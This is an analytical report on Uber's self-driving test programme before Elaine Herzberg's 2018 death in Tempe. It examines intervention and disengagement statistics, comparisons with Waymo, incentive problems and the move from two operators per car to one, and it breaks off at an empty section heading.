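# Uber's self-driving test programme before the 2018 Tempe death: intervention rates and internal warnings

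## Uber's self-driving tests and the death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car owned by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, a city on the edge of Phoenix, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat. Herzberg's death was the first recorded case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian.

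Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash. Journalists and federal investigators then found several signs of earlier trouble. The employees in the driver's seats had to take over from the software very often, and Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had caught some of its test drivers using their phones, its software had known gaps, and five days before the crash a manager had emailed executives to warn them about safety. It is hard to judge whether Uber should have foreseen a death from these signs, because a test programme exists to find faults and even a well-run one produces signs of trouble.

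### Why Uber was testing, and why in Arizona

Uber began in 2009 with a smartphone app that matches passengers with drivers. In 2015 it set up a division in Pittsburgh, the Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), to develop self-driving cars. The division grew from 40 employees to more than 1,000 by the time of the crash, according to the *Operations Factors Factual Report*, a working paper from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Uber ATG wrote the software, made the maps, equipped the cars and ran the tests. Its Tempe centre ran the cars on public roads so that the results could be used to improve the software.

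Uber had a strong commercial reason to hurry. It was losing a lot of money every quarter, and Morris (2018) explained in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* that self-driving cars could remove drivers' pay from the cost of a ride. Citing the New York Times, Morris added that Uber had planned to open a self-driving car service in Arizona by December 2018.

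In December 2016 Uber put self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco without the state's testing permit, arguing that it didn't need one because a person sat in every car. California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber hauled them to Arizona. Fortune (2016) pointed out that Uber already had work under way there, so the move may not have been only a reaction to the dispute.

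Arizona was an easy place to test. Its governor, Doug Ducey, signed a 2015 executive order supporting self-driving tests. The Arizona Department of Transportation, in its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016), gave as one reason the state was "ideal" that it required no special permit or licence.

By February 2017, people in Tempe who ordered an ordinary Uber might be picked up by a self-driving Volvo at the usual price, with Uber employees in the front seats, according to Engadget's *Uber's self-driving vehicles are picking up folks in Arizona* (2017). Uber ATG ended these rides in November 2017 to focus on development, so the cars carried no passengers in the months before the crash.

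### How a test drive worked

The automated driving system (ADS), the sensors and software that drove the car, would switch on only along routes that Uber ATG had already mapped. To map a route, an employee drove it manually while the car's cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, recorded the kerbs, lane markings, traffic signals, signs and buildings. On later trips, the ADS worked out where it was by comparing its sensor data with this map.

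To start the ADS on a mapped route, the employee in the driver's seat pulled up a red knob on the centre console and pressed a silver button behind it. The ADS then did all the driving, including steering, changing lanes, overtaking slow vehicles, turning and stopping at lights. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ATG limited the cars in Tempe to 45 mph and barred them from highways and from driving in heavy rain or snow, but allowed them to run at night.

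The person in the driver's seat, whom Uber ATG called the vehicle operator, had to watch both the road and the ADS, keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal, and take control in an emergency. The ADS switched off at once if the operator braked, steered, accelerated or pushed the red knob back down. Uber ATG relied mainly on the operator to prevent collisions, and the software had only a limited ability to brake hard on its own.

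Operators also collected data. With one or two taps on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard, they could tag unusual events outside (such as a stopped school bus), odd behaviour by the ADS, or equipment faults. When an operator took control, the tablet showed two icons for ten seconds: "Critical" for a takeover in a potentially hazardous situation, and "Autonomy" for a harmless one, usually after the ADS had done something strange. Until the autumn of 2017 a second employee in the passenger seat did the tagging on a laptop, but by the night of the crash one person did both jobs.

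The operator in the crash worked shifts from 4 p.m. to 2.30 a.m., four days a week. Each shift included a briefing on the latest software changes and ended with a debriefing of 10 to 15 minutes.

### The size of the programme and the Tempe loop

Published figures for the size of the Arizona operation differ a good deal. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives 40 test cars, 254 operators and 16 supervisors at the Tempe centre. That is about six operators per car, which makes sense given that shifts ran from 5 a.m. to 3:30 a.m. the next day. The New York Times reported 400 employees and more than 150 cars, but for the whole Phoenix area. Automotive Fleet, a trade publication, described Arizona as the base for about half of Uber's 200 self-driving cars, or roughly 100. Uber dismissed 300 test drivers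 when it closed the Tempe programme in May 2018, according to an Arizona Republic story cited in Pullen's *Uber’s Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash* (2018).

Some of the gap is probably because the NTSB counted one garage, while Uber ATG also tested in Scottsdale, which borders Tempe to the north. For Tempe alone, the NTSB's count is the one to use.

Herzberg died on the route that Uber's Tempe cars used most, an 11.2-mile loop that included the city's downtown. The NTSB found that the fleet had driven it about 50,000 times by then, or some 560,000 miles if every trip was a full lap. The operator in the crash had completed the loop 73 times with the automated driving system engaged.

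Those 50,000 laps were not all tests of the system running that night, though, because the software kept changing. A lap without incident is also poor evidence of how the system would handle a rare situation. A count in June 2018 found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in 24 hours on the stretch of road where Herzberg was crossing, and a nearby concert had probably raised the number. Most laps would have given the ADS little practice with pedestrians there.

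### The crash

At 9.58 p.m. the car, a modified Volvo XC90, was heading north on Mill Avenue on its second lap of the evening. The road was dry and lit by street lights. The ADS had been in control for about 19 minutes and was driving at 45 mph, the speed limit. Herzberg was walking her bicycle from the central median across the northbound lanes, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian, and the car did not brake for her. It was slowing gently for a right turn at the next junction, and hit her at 39 mph. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Herzberg died at the scene.

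### Interventions, disengagements, near misses and precursors

Much of the evidence about Uber's programme before the Tempe death consists of counts, which are hard to interpret without knowing what they include.

An *intervention* occurs when the operator takes control from the ADS for any reason. A *disengagement* is any end of automated control, whether the operator or the system initiates it. The two overlap, and Uber's own usage further blurred the distinction. *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*, by Anand for BuzzFeed News, describes an internal performance report in which a "critical" intervention could be a case where the system had handed control back to the driver.

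A disengagement does not imply danger. The ADS routinely disengaged when a car was about to leave the mapped area, after sounding a warning. It could also disengage suddenly because of a sensor error or a problem with recording data. On the crash trip, the system alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging a little over 19 minutes before the collision. She took the wheel three seconds later, tagged the event on the tablet, and switched the ADS back on after another ten seconds. That disengagement had no bearing on Herzberg's death, but a simple count of disengagements would include it.

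A *near miss* is an event that could have become a collision but did not. Uber ATG expected its operators to tag near misses on the tablet, and its disciplinary rules allowed it to dismiss them for wilful or reckless driving that led to one.

A *precursor* is an earlier, less serious event or condition that shares causes with a later, serious accident. Suppose three people stumble on a loose stair board and catch the banister, and then a fourth falls and breaks a hip. The stumbles were near misses, and they were also precursors because the same board caused the fall. The loose board was itself a precursor, even before anyone stepped on it. If someone had tripped over a toy on those stairs the week before, that near miss would not have been a precursor, because removing the toy would not have fixed the board. The same test applies to Uber's record. Unless an alarming incident from 2017 shared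 a cause with the Tempe crash, it doesn't help show that the crash was foreseeable.

### The NTSB

Most of what outsiders know about Uber's programme comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency. Congress charged it with investigating transport accidents, determining their probable causes and recommending ways to prevent more. It cannot write regulations or force companies to follow its recommendations.

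The National Transportation Safety Board does not assign fault. Its rules describe its investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no formal issues and no adverse parties", and federal law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the "probable cause" of the Tempe crash and listed Uber ATG's weak handling of safety among the contributing factors. These findings explain how the crash happened, while prosecutors and courts in Arizona were responsible for determining who broke the law.

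The agency also depends on the companies it investigates. An Uber ATG manager and a Volvo manager were in the group that produced the report on the car's automation, and Uber ATG supplied the data on what the ADS had detected and done. Investigators could check part of this data independently because the Volvo's factory-fitted recorders had stored much of the same information about the car's motion, and the two sets agreed. They had less evidence of how Uber ATG had supervised its operators, because the company had kept records of its video checks only when it found a violation.

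### Main dates

- **March 2017:** The technology news site Recode obtains internal Uber documents on how often operators had to take over, which Morris (2017), in *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress*, summarised.
- **September–October 2017:** Uber ATG goes from two operators in each car to one.
- **13 March 2018:** Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck operation, emails executives about frequent accidents involving the test cars. Fortune (2018) covered the email that December, after someone had leaked it to another news site, The Information.
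- **18 March 2018:** An Uber ATG test car kills Elaine Herzberg in Tempe.
- **19 November 2019:** The NTSB adopts its final report on the crash.

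## How often operators had to take over

In March 2017, a year before the crash, Johana Bhuiyan of Recode obtained internal Uber documents showing that operators were taking control of the cars about once every 0.8 miles. A year later, the New York Times reported that Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between interventions, while Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, was reporting more than 5,000. Uber's cars were well behind, but the three figures measure different things, and comparisons between them probably exaggerated the gap a great deal.

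### Two leaks from March 2017

Uber tracked three rates, according to a detailed account of Recode's documents on MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site. "Miles per intervention" was the distance a car drove before a human took over for any reason. Uber calculated a separate rate for "critical" interventions, in which the operator took over to avoid harm or damage. It also measured the distance between "bad experiences", such as hard stops and jerky driving, which were more about comfort than safety.

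Engadget's *Uber's self-driving car tests aren't going as well as planned* (2017) reported that Uber's 43 active cars drove themselves for 20,354 miles in the week ending 8 March 2017. They averaged 0.8 miles per intervention, or about 25,000 takeovers that week and nearly 600 per car. The average had changed little since January, when it was 0.9 miles. It reached 1 mile in February and then fell to 0.71. Operators took over for reasons including unclear lane markings and bad weather.

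Critical interventions were much rarer, at about one in every 245 takeovers. The cars averaged 196 miles between critical interventions that week, which means there were about 104 in total. According to TechSpot, an intervention was critical if the car would otherwise have hit a person or caused more than about $5,000 of damage. If operators applied that definition strictly, they were preventing about 15 serious accidents a day.

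Operators may not have applied the "critical" label strictly, or even consistently. From the start of February, the weekly average went from 125 miles per critical intervention to 50, then 160, 115 and 196. Chance can't explain swings that large. Even if the cars drove only 5,000 miles a week, 125 miles per critical intervention would mean about 40 interventions, and 50 miles would mean about 100. Something else must have changed from week to week, perhaps the software, the routes or the way operators used the label.

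Anand obtained figures for individual routes in Arizona in the week of 5 March. On Scottsdale Road, a straight, multi-lane 24-mile stretch, the cars averaged 0.67 miles per intervention and 2 miles per bad experience. On a loop at Arizona State University they averaged 1.3 miles per intervention and 7 miles per bad experience, both better than the week before. Uber's staff still described the passenger experience that week as "not great". The previous week included one "harmful" incident, meaning one that might have injured somebody.

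The cars on the university loop also drove 449 miles without a critical intervention, but this is only weak evidence that they performed better there. At the fleet's average of one critical intervention per 196 miles, a stretch that long without any would happen by chance about one time in ten.

Accounts of the leaks disagree about whether Uber's average of 0.8 miles between takeovers included critical interventions. PYMNTS's *Uber Report Shows Self-Driving Cars Still Need Significant Work* stated that it left them out, while MyJoyOnline described it as covering takeovers for any reason. The disagreement makes no practical difference, because adding the 104 critical interventions to 25,000 takeovers leaves the average at 0.8 miles.

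Reports conflict on whether Uber counted disengagements at the end of a trip. IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* reported that Uber left these out, along with accidental disengagements. But Uber told Anand that its disengagements could include the moment when a car returned control to a human towards the end of a trip. TechSpot listed accidental and end-of-trip disengagements as problems that operators stepped in to prevent, which makes little sense and is probably a misreading.

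If each of the 128 passenger trips on the university loop that week ended with one such handover, those handovers would make up more than a third of all interventions, since 449 miles at 1.3 miles per intervention works out to about 345. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 2.1 miles per intervention without any change in the software.

### The 13-mile target

The best-known figure comes from Wakabayashi's *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash*, published in the New York Times within a week of Herzberg's death. Wakabayashi reported that, as of March 2018, Uber was "struggling to meet its target of 13 miles per 'intervention'" in Arizona. The story drew on 100 pages of company documents and two people familiar with the Phoenix operation.

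Uber wanted its cars to average 13 miles between human interventions. Boing Boing (2018) mistakenly reported that they did, and others have repeated the mistake. The actual average was presumably lower, but Wakabayashi did not give it.

He also did not define "intervention". Timothy Lee, writing for Ars Technica, first assumed that the figure covered only takeovers for safety, as California's figures did. A reader persuaded him that it might cover every takeover, and he rewrote the article to say that he didn't know. According to the 2017 leak, Uber's cars were already averaging 196 miles between critical interventions in March 2017, so a target of 13 miles a year later would make no sense for critical interventions alone. The target almost certainly covered a much broader class of takeovers, including harmless ones.

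In his warning email of 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller reportedly wrote that operators were having to take over every one to three miles. This could be consistent with the Times story that Uber was struggling to meet its target, if "struggling" meant missing it by a factor of four or more. Miller might also have been counting more kinds of takeover, or describing different routes. Nobody has published the definitions needed to tell which explanation is right.

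| Period | Cars | Miles per intervention | What it covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Whole fleet | 0.9 | Takeovers for any reason | MyJoyOnline |
| Week ending 8 March 2017 | Whole fleet | 0.8 | Takeovers for any reason, probably without end-of-trip handovers | IBTimes UK |
| Week ending 8 March 2017 | Whole fleet | 196 | Critical interventions only | MyJoyOnline |
| Week of 5 March 2017 | Scottsdale Road | 0.67 | All interventions, perhaps with end-of-trip handovers | Anand |
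| Week of 5 March 2017 | Arizona State University loop | 1.3 | All interventions, perhaps with end-of-trip handovers | Anand |
| March 2018 | Arizona | 13 (target) | Undefined, probably all interventions | Wakabayashi |
| March 2018 | Unspecified | 1 to 3 | Undefined | Miller's email |

The published figures don't show how much Uber's cars improved between March 2017 and March 2018. The distance between interventions may have risen from 0.8 miles to about 13, which would be a big advance, or only to between one and three, which would be a modest one. In 2020, Efrati reported in The Information that Uber's car still couldn't drive more than half a mile without encountering a problem.

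### What moves the number besides the software

Some of the variation comes from the operators, since a nervous one would take over more often than a relaxed one in the same car on the same street. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who advised the US Department of Transportation on automation, told Anand that, judging by Uber's figures, operators seemed to be regularly stepping in out of caution, with no accident imminent. He also warned against judging Uber's progress from a single week.

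*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists further reasons why the rate can change. Drivers may take over less as they come to trust a car, even if the software has not improved. Engineers may change the threshold at which the system disengages by itself. A team testing a newly developed component will also see more disengagements than one driving a finished system, so ambitious testing can be mistaken for poor performance.

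Apple's reports to California show how much a disengagement rate can change in a year. In 2018 its cars covered almost 80,000 miles with a disengagement about every mile, according to Fortune (2021), so Uber's 2017 rate wasn't unique. The next year Apple reported one every 118 miles, over only 7,544 miles of driving. A change in what Apple counted, or in where and how it tested, more likely explains most of the jump than a hundredfold improvement in its software in a year when its cars drove a tenth as far.

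### The comparison with Waymo and Cruise

For 2017, Waymo reported 63 disengagements to California over 352,545 miles, or one every 5,596 miles. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, reported about one every 1,250 miles. Waymo looks 430 times better than Uber, and Cruise almost 100 times better, when compared with Uber's target of 13 miles per intervention. The year before, IBTimes UK compared Waymo's 5,128 miles per disengagement in 2016 with Uber's figure of about one mile and ran the headline *Alphabet's Waymo '5,000 times better' than Uber at autonomous driving, statistics show*.

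These ratios compare a narrow count with a broad one. The reports that companies filed in California covered only takeovers made because the technology had failed or because safety required it. They didn't cover a driver taking over to steer a stuck car past a construction site when there was no danger of a crash. In its January 2017 filing, which Anand quotes, Waymo said its cars switched in and out of autonomous mode many times a day. These disengagements numbered "in the many thousands on an annual basis", and Waymo considered the vast majority routine. It reported 124 that year. If "many thousands" meant 10,000, Waymo's cars would have averaged 64 miles between disengagements of all kinds.

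Uber's critical interventions are a better match for what Waymo reported. Uber averaged 196 miles between them in March 2017, and Waymo's latest figure was 5,128 miles, about 26 times as far. But Uber counted an intervention as critical only if a person would otherwise have been hit or serious damage would have followed, while Waymo's reports included milder events. Google's estimate of the accidents its drivers had prevented might be a closer match. Fortune (2016), citing Google's filing to California, reported that Google's cars would have had 13 accidents without a takeover and been at fault in 10 of them. The cars had driven 424,331 miles on public roads, which works out to one prevented accident per 33,000 miles, about 170 times Uber's 196.

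Uber's rate of critical interventions was somewhere between 26 and 170 times Google's intervention rate, depending on which of Google's counts one uses and whether Uber's operators used "critical" as the company defined it. No exact ratio is available because there is no Uber figure based on California's definition. Uber had not yet had to file a report in California, and Arizona required none.

The companies also drove on different roads, which makes their rates harder to compare. In 2017 Morris suggested in Uber's defence that many of its miles came from urban Pittsburgh, arguably a harder place to drive than a Californian highway. That defence was weaker by 2018, because the 13-mile target was for Arizona. Lee pointed out that many people consider the wide suburban streets around Phoenix among the easiest in the country for a self-driving car, while Cruise's chief executive boasted of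 testing in the chaos of San Francisco. Easy roads didn't always help Uber, whose cars did worse on the long, straight Scottsdale Road than on the university loop.

Uber objected to the comparison at the time. A spokesman told the Times that the rate depended on the type of road, the kind of test and how engineers had configured the software. Ridesharing Forum's *Uber Metrics for Autonomous Vehicle Performance* reproduced a longer statement, which it attributed to Time magazine. In that statement, Uber denied that miles per intervention showed how safe its testing was as a whole. Uber called the figure one of many metrics for tracking the system's improvement, and one of the least useful without context. It added that companies may define interventions differently.

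Uber was right on all of these points. But differences between companies can't explain why it was struggling to meet its 13-mile target, which it had chosen for its own cars on its own routes, using its own definition. One of Lee's readers made another good point, which doesn't depend on disengagement data. Waymo was by then running some cars with nobody in the driver's seat, and people would have noticed if those cars had regularly been stopping in the middle of the street.

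### 43,000 interventions

Uber's 50,000 laps of the 11.2-mile Tempe loop come to about 560,000 miles. If operators took over once every 13 miles throughout, they would have intervened about 43,000 times on that loop alone.

The estimate of 43,000 interventions assumes a constant rate of one every 13 miles, and that assumption is surely false. Uber kept changing its software, and its cars were having trouble reaching the 13-mile target. The total would be about 187,000 at one intervention every three miles, and 700,000 at one every 0.8 miles. The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, provided that the laps were complete and Uber counted every kind of intervention.

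Any of these totals would show that the software was immature. Even at 13 miles per intervention, a lap would have involved nearly one intervention on average, and if they came at random, only about four laps in ten would have had none. A taxi service can't run a car like that without someone at the wheel. Walker Smith told Anand in 2017 that a company would want "far better performance" before taking out its safety drivers.

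It is a much longer step from 43,000 interventions to a death. An intervention is a case in which the operator did act. For the software's failures to kill somebody, the car has to get into a situation that would be fatal if nobody stepped in, and the operator then has to miss it. The expected number of deaths is roughly

deaths = N × p × q

where N is the number of times the car needs help, p is the share of those cases that would kill someone if the operator did nothing, and q is the chance that the operator fails to act in time. The leaked figures give a rough idea of N. They give no value for p or q.

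The risk of a death depends heavily on how often operators fail to take over when needed. In an invented example, operators need to take over in 43,000 cases, and one in a thousand of those, or 43, would be fatal without help. If operators miss one case in a hundred, the expected number of deaths is 0.43, which means about one chance in three of at least one death. If they miss one in ten thousand, the chance is below one in 200, though the intervention count is the same.

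Someone at Uber who had all of these numbers in February 2018, including p and q, could have known that the programme was dangerous but would have had no reason to expect a death in March. At 0.43 expected deaths per 560,000 miles, a death would occur once every 1.3 million miles on average. If deaths occur at random, there is a 90% chance that the first would come between 67,000 and 3.9 million miles.

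A long run without interventions can make a system look safer than it is. Otto, Uber's self-driving truck division, sent a truck down a Colorado highway with nobody at the wheel in October 2016, after completing five consecutive test runs, 625 miles in total, without a human needing to intervene. Steven Shladover, who chaired a national research committee on vehicle automation, told Anand that this "tells nothing about whether the system is safe". He said that crashes happen when some other driver does something stupid, and that a few hundred hours of driving won't produce enough of those moments.

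On the last trip in Tempe, Vasquez last switched on the automated driving system 19 minutes before the crash, and the car had gone roughly nine miles since then without a takeover. At one intervention per 13 miles, about half of all gaps would be at least that long, so a supervisor looking only at the count would have seen nothing wrong. But the average distance between interventions also rises when an operator is looking at her phone and fails to take over when she should.

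### Rewarding operators for waiting

Koopman and Osyk (2019) object, in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, that reporting disengagements rewards developers for intervening less. A company that wants a better figure can improve its software, which is slow and expensive, or encourage its operators to wait another second before taking over. Waiting avoids a disengagement if the car corrects itself, but leaves the operator less time to prevent a crash if it doesn't.

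Koopman and Osyk would instead judge a test programme by its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the testing is acceptably safe. It has to cover both how often the software is likely to fail and how well human supervisors can cope with failures of that kind and frequency. The two are connected because people find it harder to stay alert as failures become rarer. In *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system*, Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, argues that once a car makes only one error every 100 miles, watching it gets boring and diligence slips. He gives this as one reason most teams put two people in the car.

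Better software can make testing more dangerous if operators pay less attention when they rarely have to step in. Suppose a car needs help every 13 miles and its busy operator misses one case in 10,000. A failure then gets past both car and operator every 130,000 miles. If better software needs help only every 1,300 miles, but the bored operator misses one case in 50, a failure gets past both every 65,000 miles, twice as often. These numbers are invented, and an operator's attention may not fade that badly. But the risk depends on both how often the car needs help and what share of those cases the operator misses, and the disengagement rate measures only the first.

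Robbie Miller came to a similar view. The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019) quotes him calling miles per disengagement "a bad metric for measuring progress" and "not meaningful in terms of safety". He accused companies of using absurd definitions to leave out thousands of safety-related disengagements, which made companies that reported honestly look much further behind. He also argued that the metric encourages safety drivers not to disengage in unsafe situations. Miller didn't think that a rate such as the one-to-three-mile figure in his email could prove that Uber's testing was unsafe, although people use it as proof.

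Uber acknowledged in its November 2018 safety report that some of its ways of measuring progress before the crash had created "perverse incentives", according to Business Insider. Uber's self-driving division, like the rest of the industry, had believed that the more miles a car drove without human help, the smarter it was. If managers focus too much on that number, employees may feel pressure not to take control even when they should.

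Uber's comfort metric created a similar problem. In November 2017 a member of the product team asked engineers to aim for at most one "bad experience" per ride at a big demonstration planned for the end of 2018. Software developers told Business Insider that because the software was so immature, the easy way to make rides smoother was to let the car ignore some of the things it detected, whether or not they were real.

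The incentive problem is a reason to distrust the figures, and perhaps the managers who relied on them, but it doesn't explain Vasquez's missed takeover. She was looking down instead of at the road, and there is no evidence that she held back to protect Uber's average.

### Do disengagements track collisions?

Uber's disengagement figures would be a much stronger warning if disengagement rates predicted collisions, but this is hard to test because the operator is there to prevent collisions. *TreeIRL* (2025), a study of driving software that included road tests, states that collisions in such tests will always be zero because the safety driver takes over before any can happen. The test team therefore measured the miles between takeovers prompted by unsafe behaviour. It also separately counted takeovers that prevented a collision with the vehicle ahead, a traffic light violation or a collision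 with a vehicle cutting in. This is a reasonable way for one team to track particular faults with one set of definitions, but it still relies on the assumption that fewer takeovers mean a safer car.

*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched California's collision reports from 2015 to 2019 with the disengagement reports for the same years, and identified the causes of 41 disengagements that came just before a crash. Problems with the car's perception, hardware or software caused none of them. Some disengagements that appeared in the collision reports were missing from the companies' disengagement reports.

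A company with buggy software will have many disengagements, but the ones that preceded crashes had other causes, such as reckless driving by someone else. This weakens the case for using the disengagement rate to forecast crashes. However, operators may have caught the software's failures in time, which would keep those failures from appearing among the crashes. A study of crashes that follow a disengagement will also tend to miss those in which nobody reacted, and the Tempe crash came very close to being one.

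*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) examined 145 crashes in San Francisco between December 2019 and November 2022, all involving cars with a safety driver. The automated system was still driving in 119 of them (82%) and had disengaged right before the crash in the other 26. The Tempe crash would technically fall in the second group, because Vasquez's steering switched the system off 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, though few people would call that a takeover.

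Disengagement rates don't track accident rates well over time either. *Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* (2023) found that accidents per mile among test cars in California tripled from 2017 to 2018, to about one every 20,000 miles. Over the same period, Waymo's disengagement rate halved, to one every 11,017 miles, according to Waymo (2019). This is weak evidence, since the accident rate covers the whole industry and the disengagement rate only one company. Many of the accidents were also trivial. As the IIHS, a road safety institute funded by insurers, points out, California required a report for any property damage, so the data include many bumps that human drivers would never have to report to the police.

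The fixed ratios some writers use to convert disengagements into accidents don't work for disengagements counted a different way. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) cites earlier research that found one accident for every 178 disengagements. At that ratio, the 43,000 interventions on the Tempe loop would mean about 240 accidents. According to the NTSB, Uber's records listed 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode across all its test locations between September 2016 and March 2018. In one of them, the takeover itself led to the collision, when an operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

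*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an industry estimate, drawn from Waymo's simulated replays, that only 2% to 8% of critical disengagements would have ended in a collision without human help. If the same held for Uber's 104 critical interventions in the week ending 8 March 2017, operators prevented between two and eight collisions that week, and even two would be a lot for 43 cars. Under Uber's own definition, they prevented 104 serious accidents. The true number may well be nearer the two-to-eight range, because an operator who takes over can't know what the car would have done next.

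Other researchers use disengagements as a stand-in for reliability without checking the link to collisions. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025), which describes a public collection of reliability data, treats the disengagement rate as representative of the reliability of a car's AI. This is defensible if "reliable" means the system keeps driving without help. Herzberg's death shows why that differs from safety, because the system kept driving until a fraction of a second before it hit her.

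On this evidence, a high disengagement rate is a fair sign of unfinished software but a poor predictor of collisions. The studies can't rule out a link between disengagement rates and collisions, since the operators' interventions would hide it. They do show that nobody could have credibly estimated the risk of a fatal crash from Uber's rate in early 2018.

### California drops the count

California has since dropped this measure. From 2014 it required companies with testing permits to report each year how often safety drivers took control because of technology failures or other concerns. The last set of reports, covering December 2024 to November 2025, came out in February 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across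 companies".

The campaign group Consumer Watchdog still compared the companies in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*, setting Nuro's figure against nearly 20,000 miles for Waymo and 60,000 for Zoox, another robotaxi company. If these figures measured how good the cars were, Zoox's would be three times as good as Waymo's.

California's DMV removed the annual disengagement reports from its draft rules in December 2025, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. It adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026 and announced them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some provisions took effect at once, and the department is phasing in others. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says it removed disengagement reporting because such reporting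 "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

The same document describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. That seems inconsistent with Waymo's practice of leaving out thousands of routine disengagements and telling the DMV so. It also conflicts with the DMV's own description of the reports two months before it adopted the new rules. Either the DMV accepted incomplete reports for years or, as seems more likely, its explanation overstates how broad the old rule was. The answer makes little difference to the comparison with Uber, because Waymo's published figures left out routine disengagements in either case.

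Companies must now report system failures, meaning malfunctions that stop the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving and lead the test driver to take over. They must also report collisions, miles travelled, hard braking and when a driverless car gets stuck. The February proposal defined hard braking as braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slowing by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or higher.

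These measures are harder to improve by telling an operator to wait before taking over, but they wouldn't necessarily have given more warning of a crash like the one in Tempe. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure on that trip, and the car didn't brake hard before it hit Herzberg. Of the events on California's new list, only the collision would clearly have required a report.

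## One operator instead of two, with little checking

An intervention count mostly records problems that someone in the car noticed. In autumn 2017, Uber ATG cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked whether the remaining operator was watching the road.

### The two-person crew

Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022), a feature about Vasquez and the test programme, describes how the two-person crew was supposed to work. The operator in the left seat watched the road and called out each cyclist, pedestrian and stop sign, and a colleague in the right seat used a laptop to check that the software had detected it. If the car made a mistake, the operator took control and the colleague recorded the mistake.

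This routine also helped keep the driver attentive, because they had to look ahead to announce what was there, and a colleague would notice if the announcements stopped.

After the crash, an Uber spokeswoman played down the role, telling CityLab (2018) that the person in the passenger seat was there strictly to take notes and had never been responsible for the car's safety. But the co-pilot, as Uber ATG called this person, also had to spot abnormal driving by the car, call out road signs, help with navigation and talk to the base, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the working paper on how Uber ATG ran its tests. Ryan Kelley, a former operator in Pittsburgh, told CityLab that co-pilots watched the sidewalks for people who might dart into traffic.

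Uber may well be right that it never made co-pilots responsible for preventing collisions. But co-pilots still spent part of each shift looking out of the windscreen, and after the change there was no second person in the car to do so.

### Why Uber made the change

Uber ATG merged the two jobs in September and October 2017, after fitting the cars with the dashboard tablet. Uber told the NTSB that the tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person to do while also watching the road. It called the change an operational decision that let it run more test cars. Vasquez had begun her training as an event tagger, the person with the laptop, and became a sole operator on 25 October.

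Uber gave CityLab a slightly different explanation. It said its tests had shown that staff could annotate each intervention from the car's logs once it was back at base, so nobody needed to do it in real time. This seems inconsistent with Uber ATG's instruction to operators to tag events as soon as they safely could, though perhaps the tags marked the moment and the logs supplied the detail. Both explanations cover who would take the notes but not the loss of a second person in the car.

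Employees heard other reasons for the change. Some understood that the technology had improved, according to Wired, while others heard that Uber wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles. Uber denies that cost was a factor. Vasquez told investigators that the change coincided with the arrival of a new chief executive and "seemed to be more a policy decision than an advancement in the technology", as quoted in techyes.pages.dev's *Uber self driving crash death reason ntsb dcouments* (2019). Uber replied that it had decided on the change before the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, took over.

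Paying a second operator in every car would have added little to the division's spending. Operators earned about $20 to $24 an hour, and by late 2017 the fleet was driving 84,000 miles a week, according to Wired. At an average of 20 to 30 mph, which fits the lap times in Tempe, that is 2,800 to 4,200 hours of driving a week. A second person in every car would therefore have cost roughly $60,000 to $100,000 a week, or $3 million to $5 million a year before benefits, in a division that was spending hundreds of millions.

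A shortage of trained people is a more convincing motive than a shortage of money, and it fits Uber's stated reason. The fleet had driven its first million miles by September 2017 and reached two million by December. Jonathan Barentine, who trained operators in Tempe, told Wired that the mileage goals were "pretty purposely outrageous". A company that wants as many miles as possible from a fixed number of operators can nearly double the number of cars it sends out by splitting up the pairs.

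By March 2018, though, Uber probably had enough operators in Tempe to put two back in most of its cars there. The centre's 254 operators worked in ten teams, and the NTSB's shift table shows three on duty at 9 p.m. on a Sunday, the day and hour of Vasquez's last drive. If the teams were equal in size, about 76 operators were available for 40 cars, enough for 38 pairs. Illness, breaks and training would have reduced that number, but Uber probably did not have all 40 cars on the road at once.

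### Objections from staff

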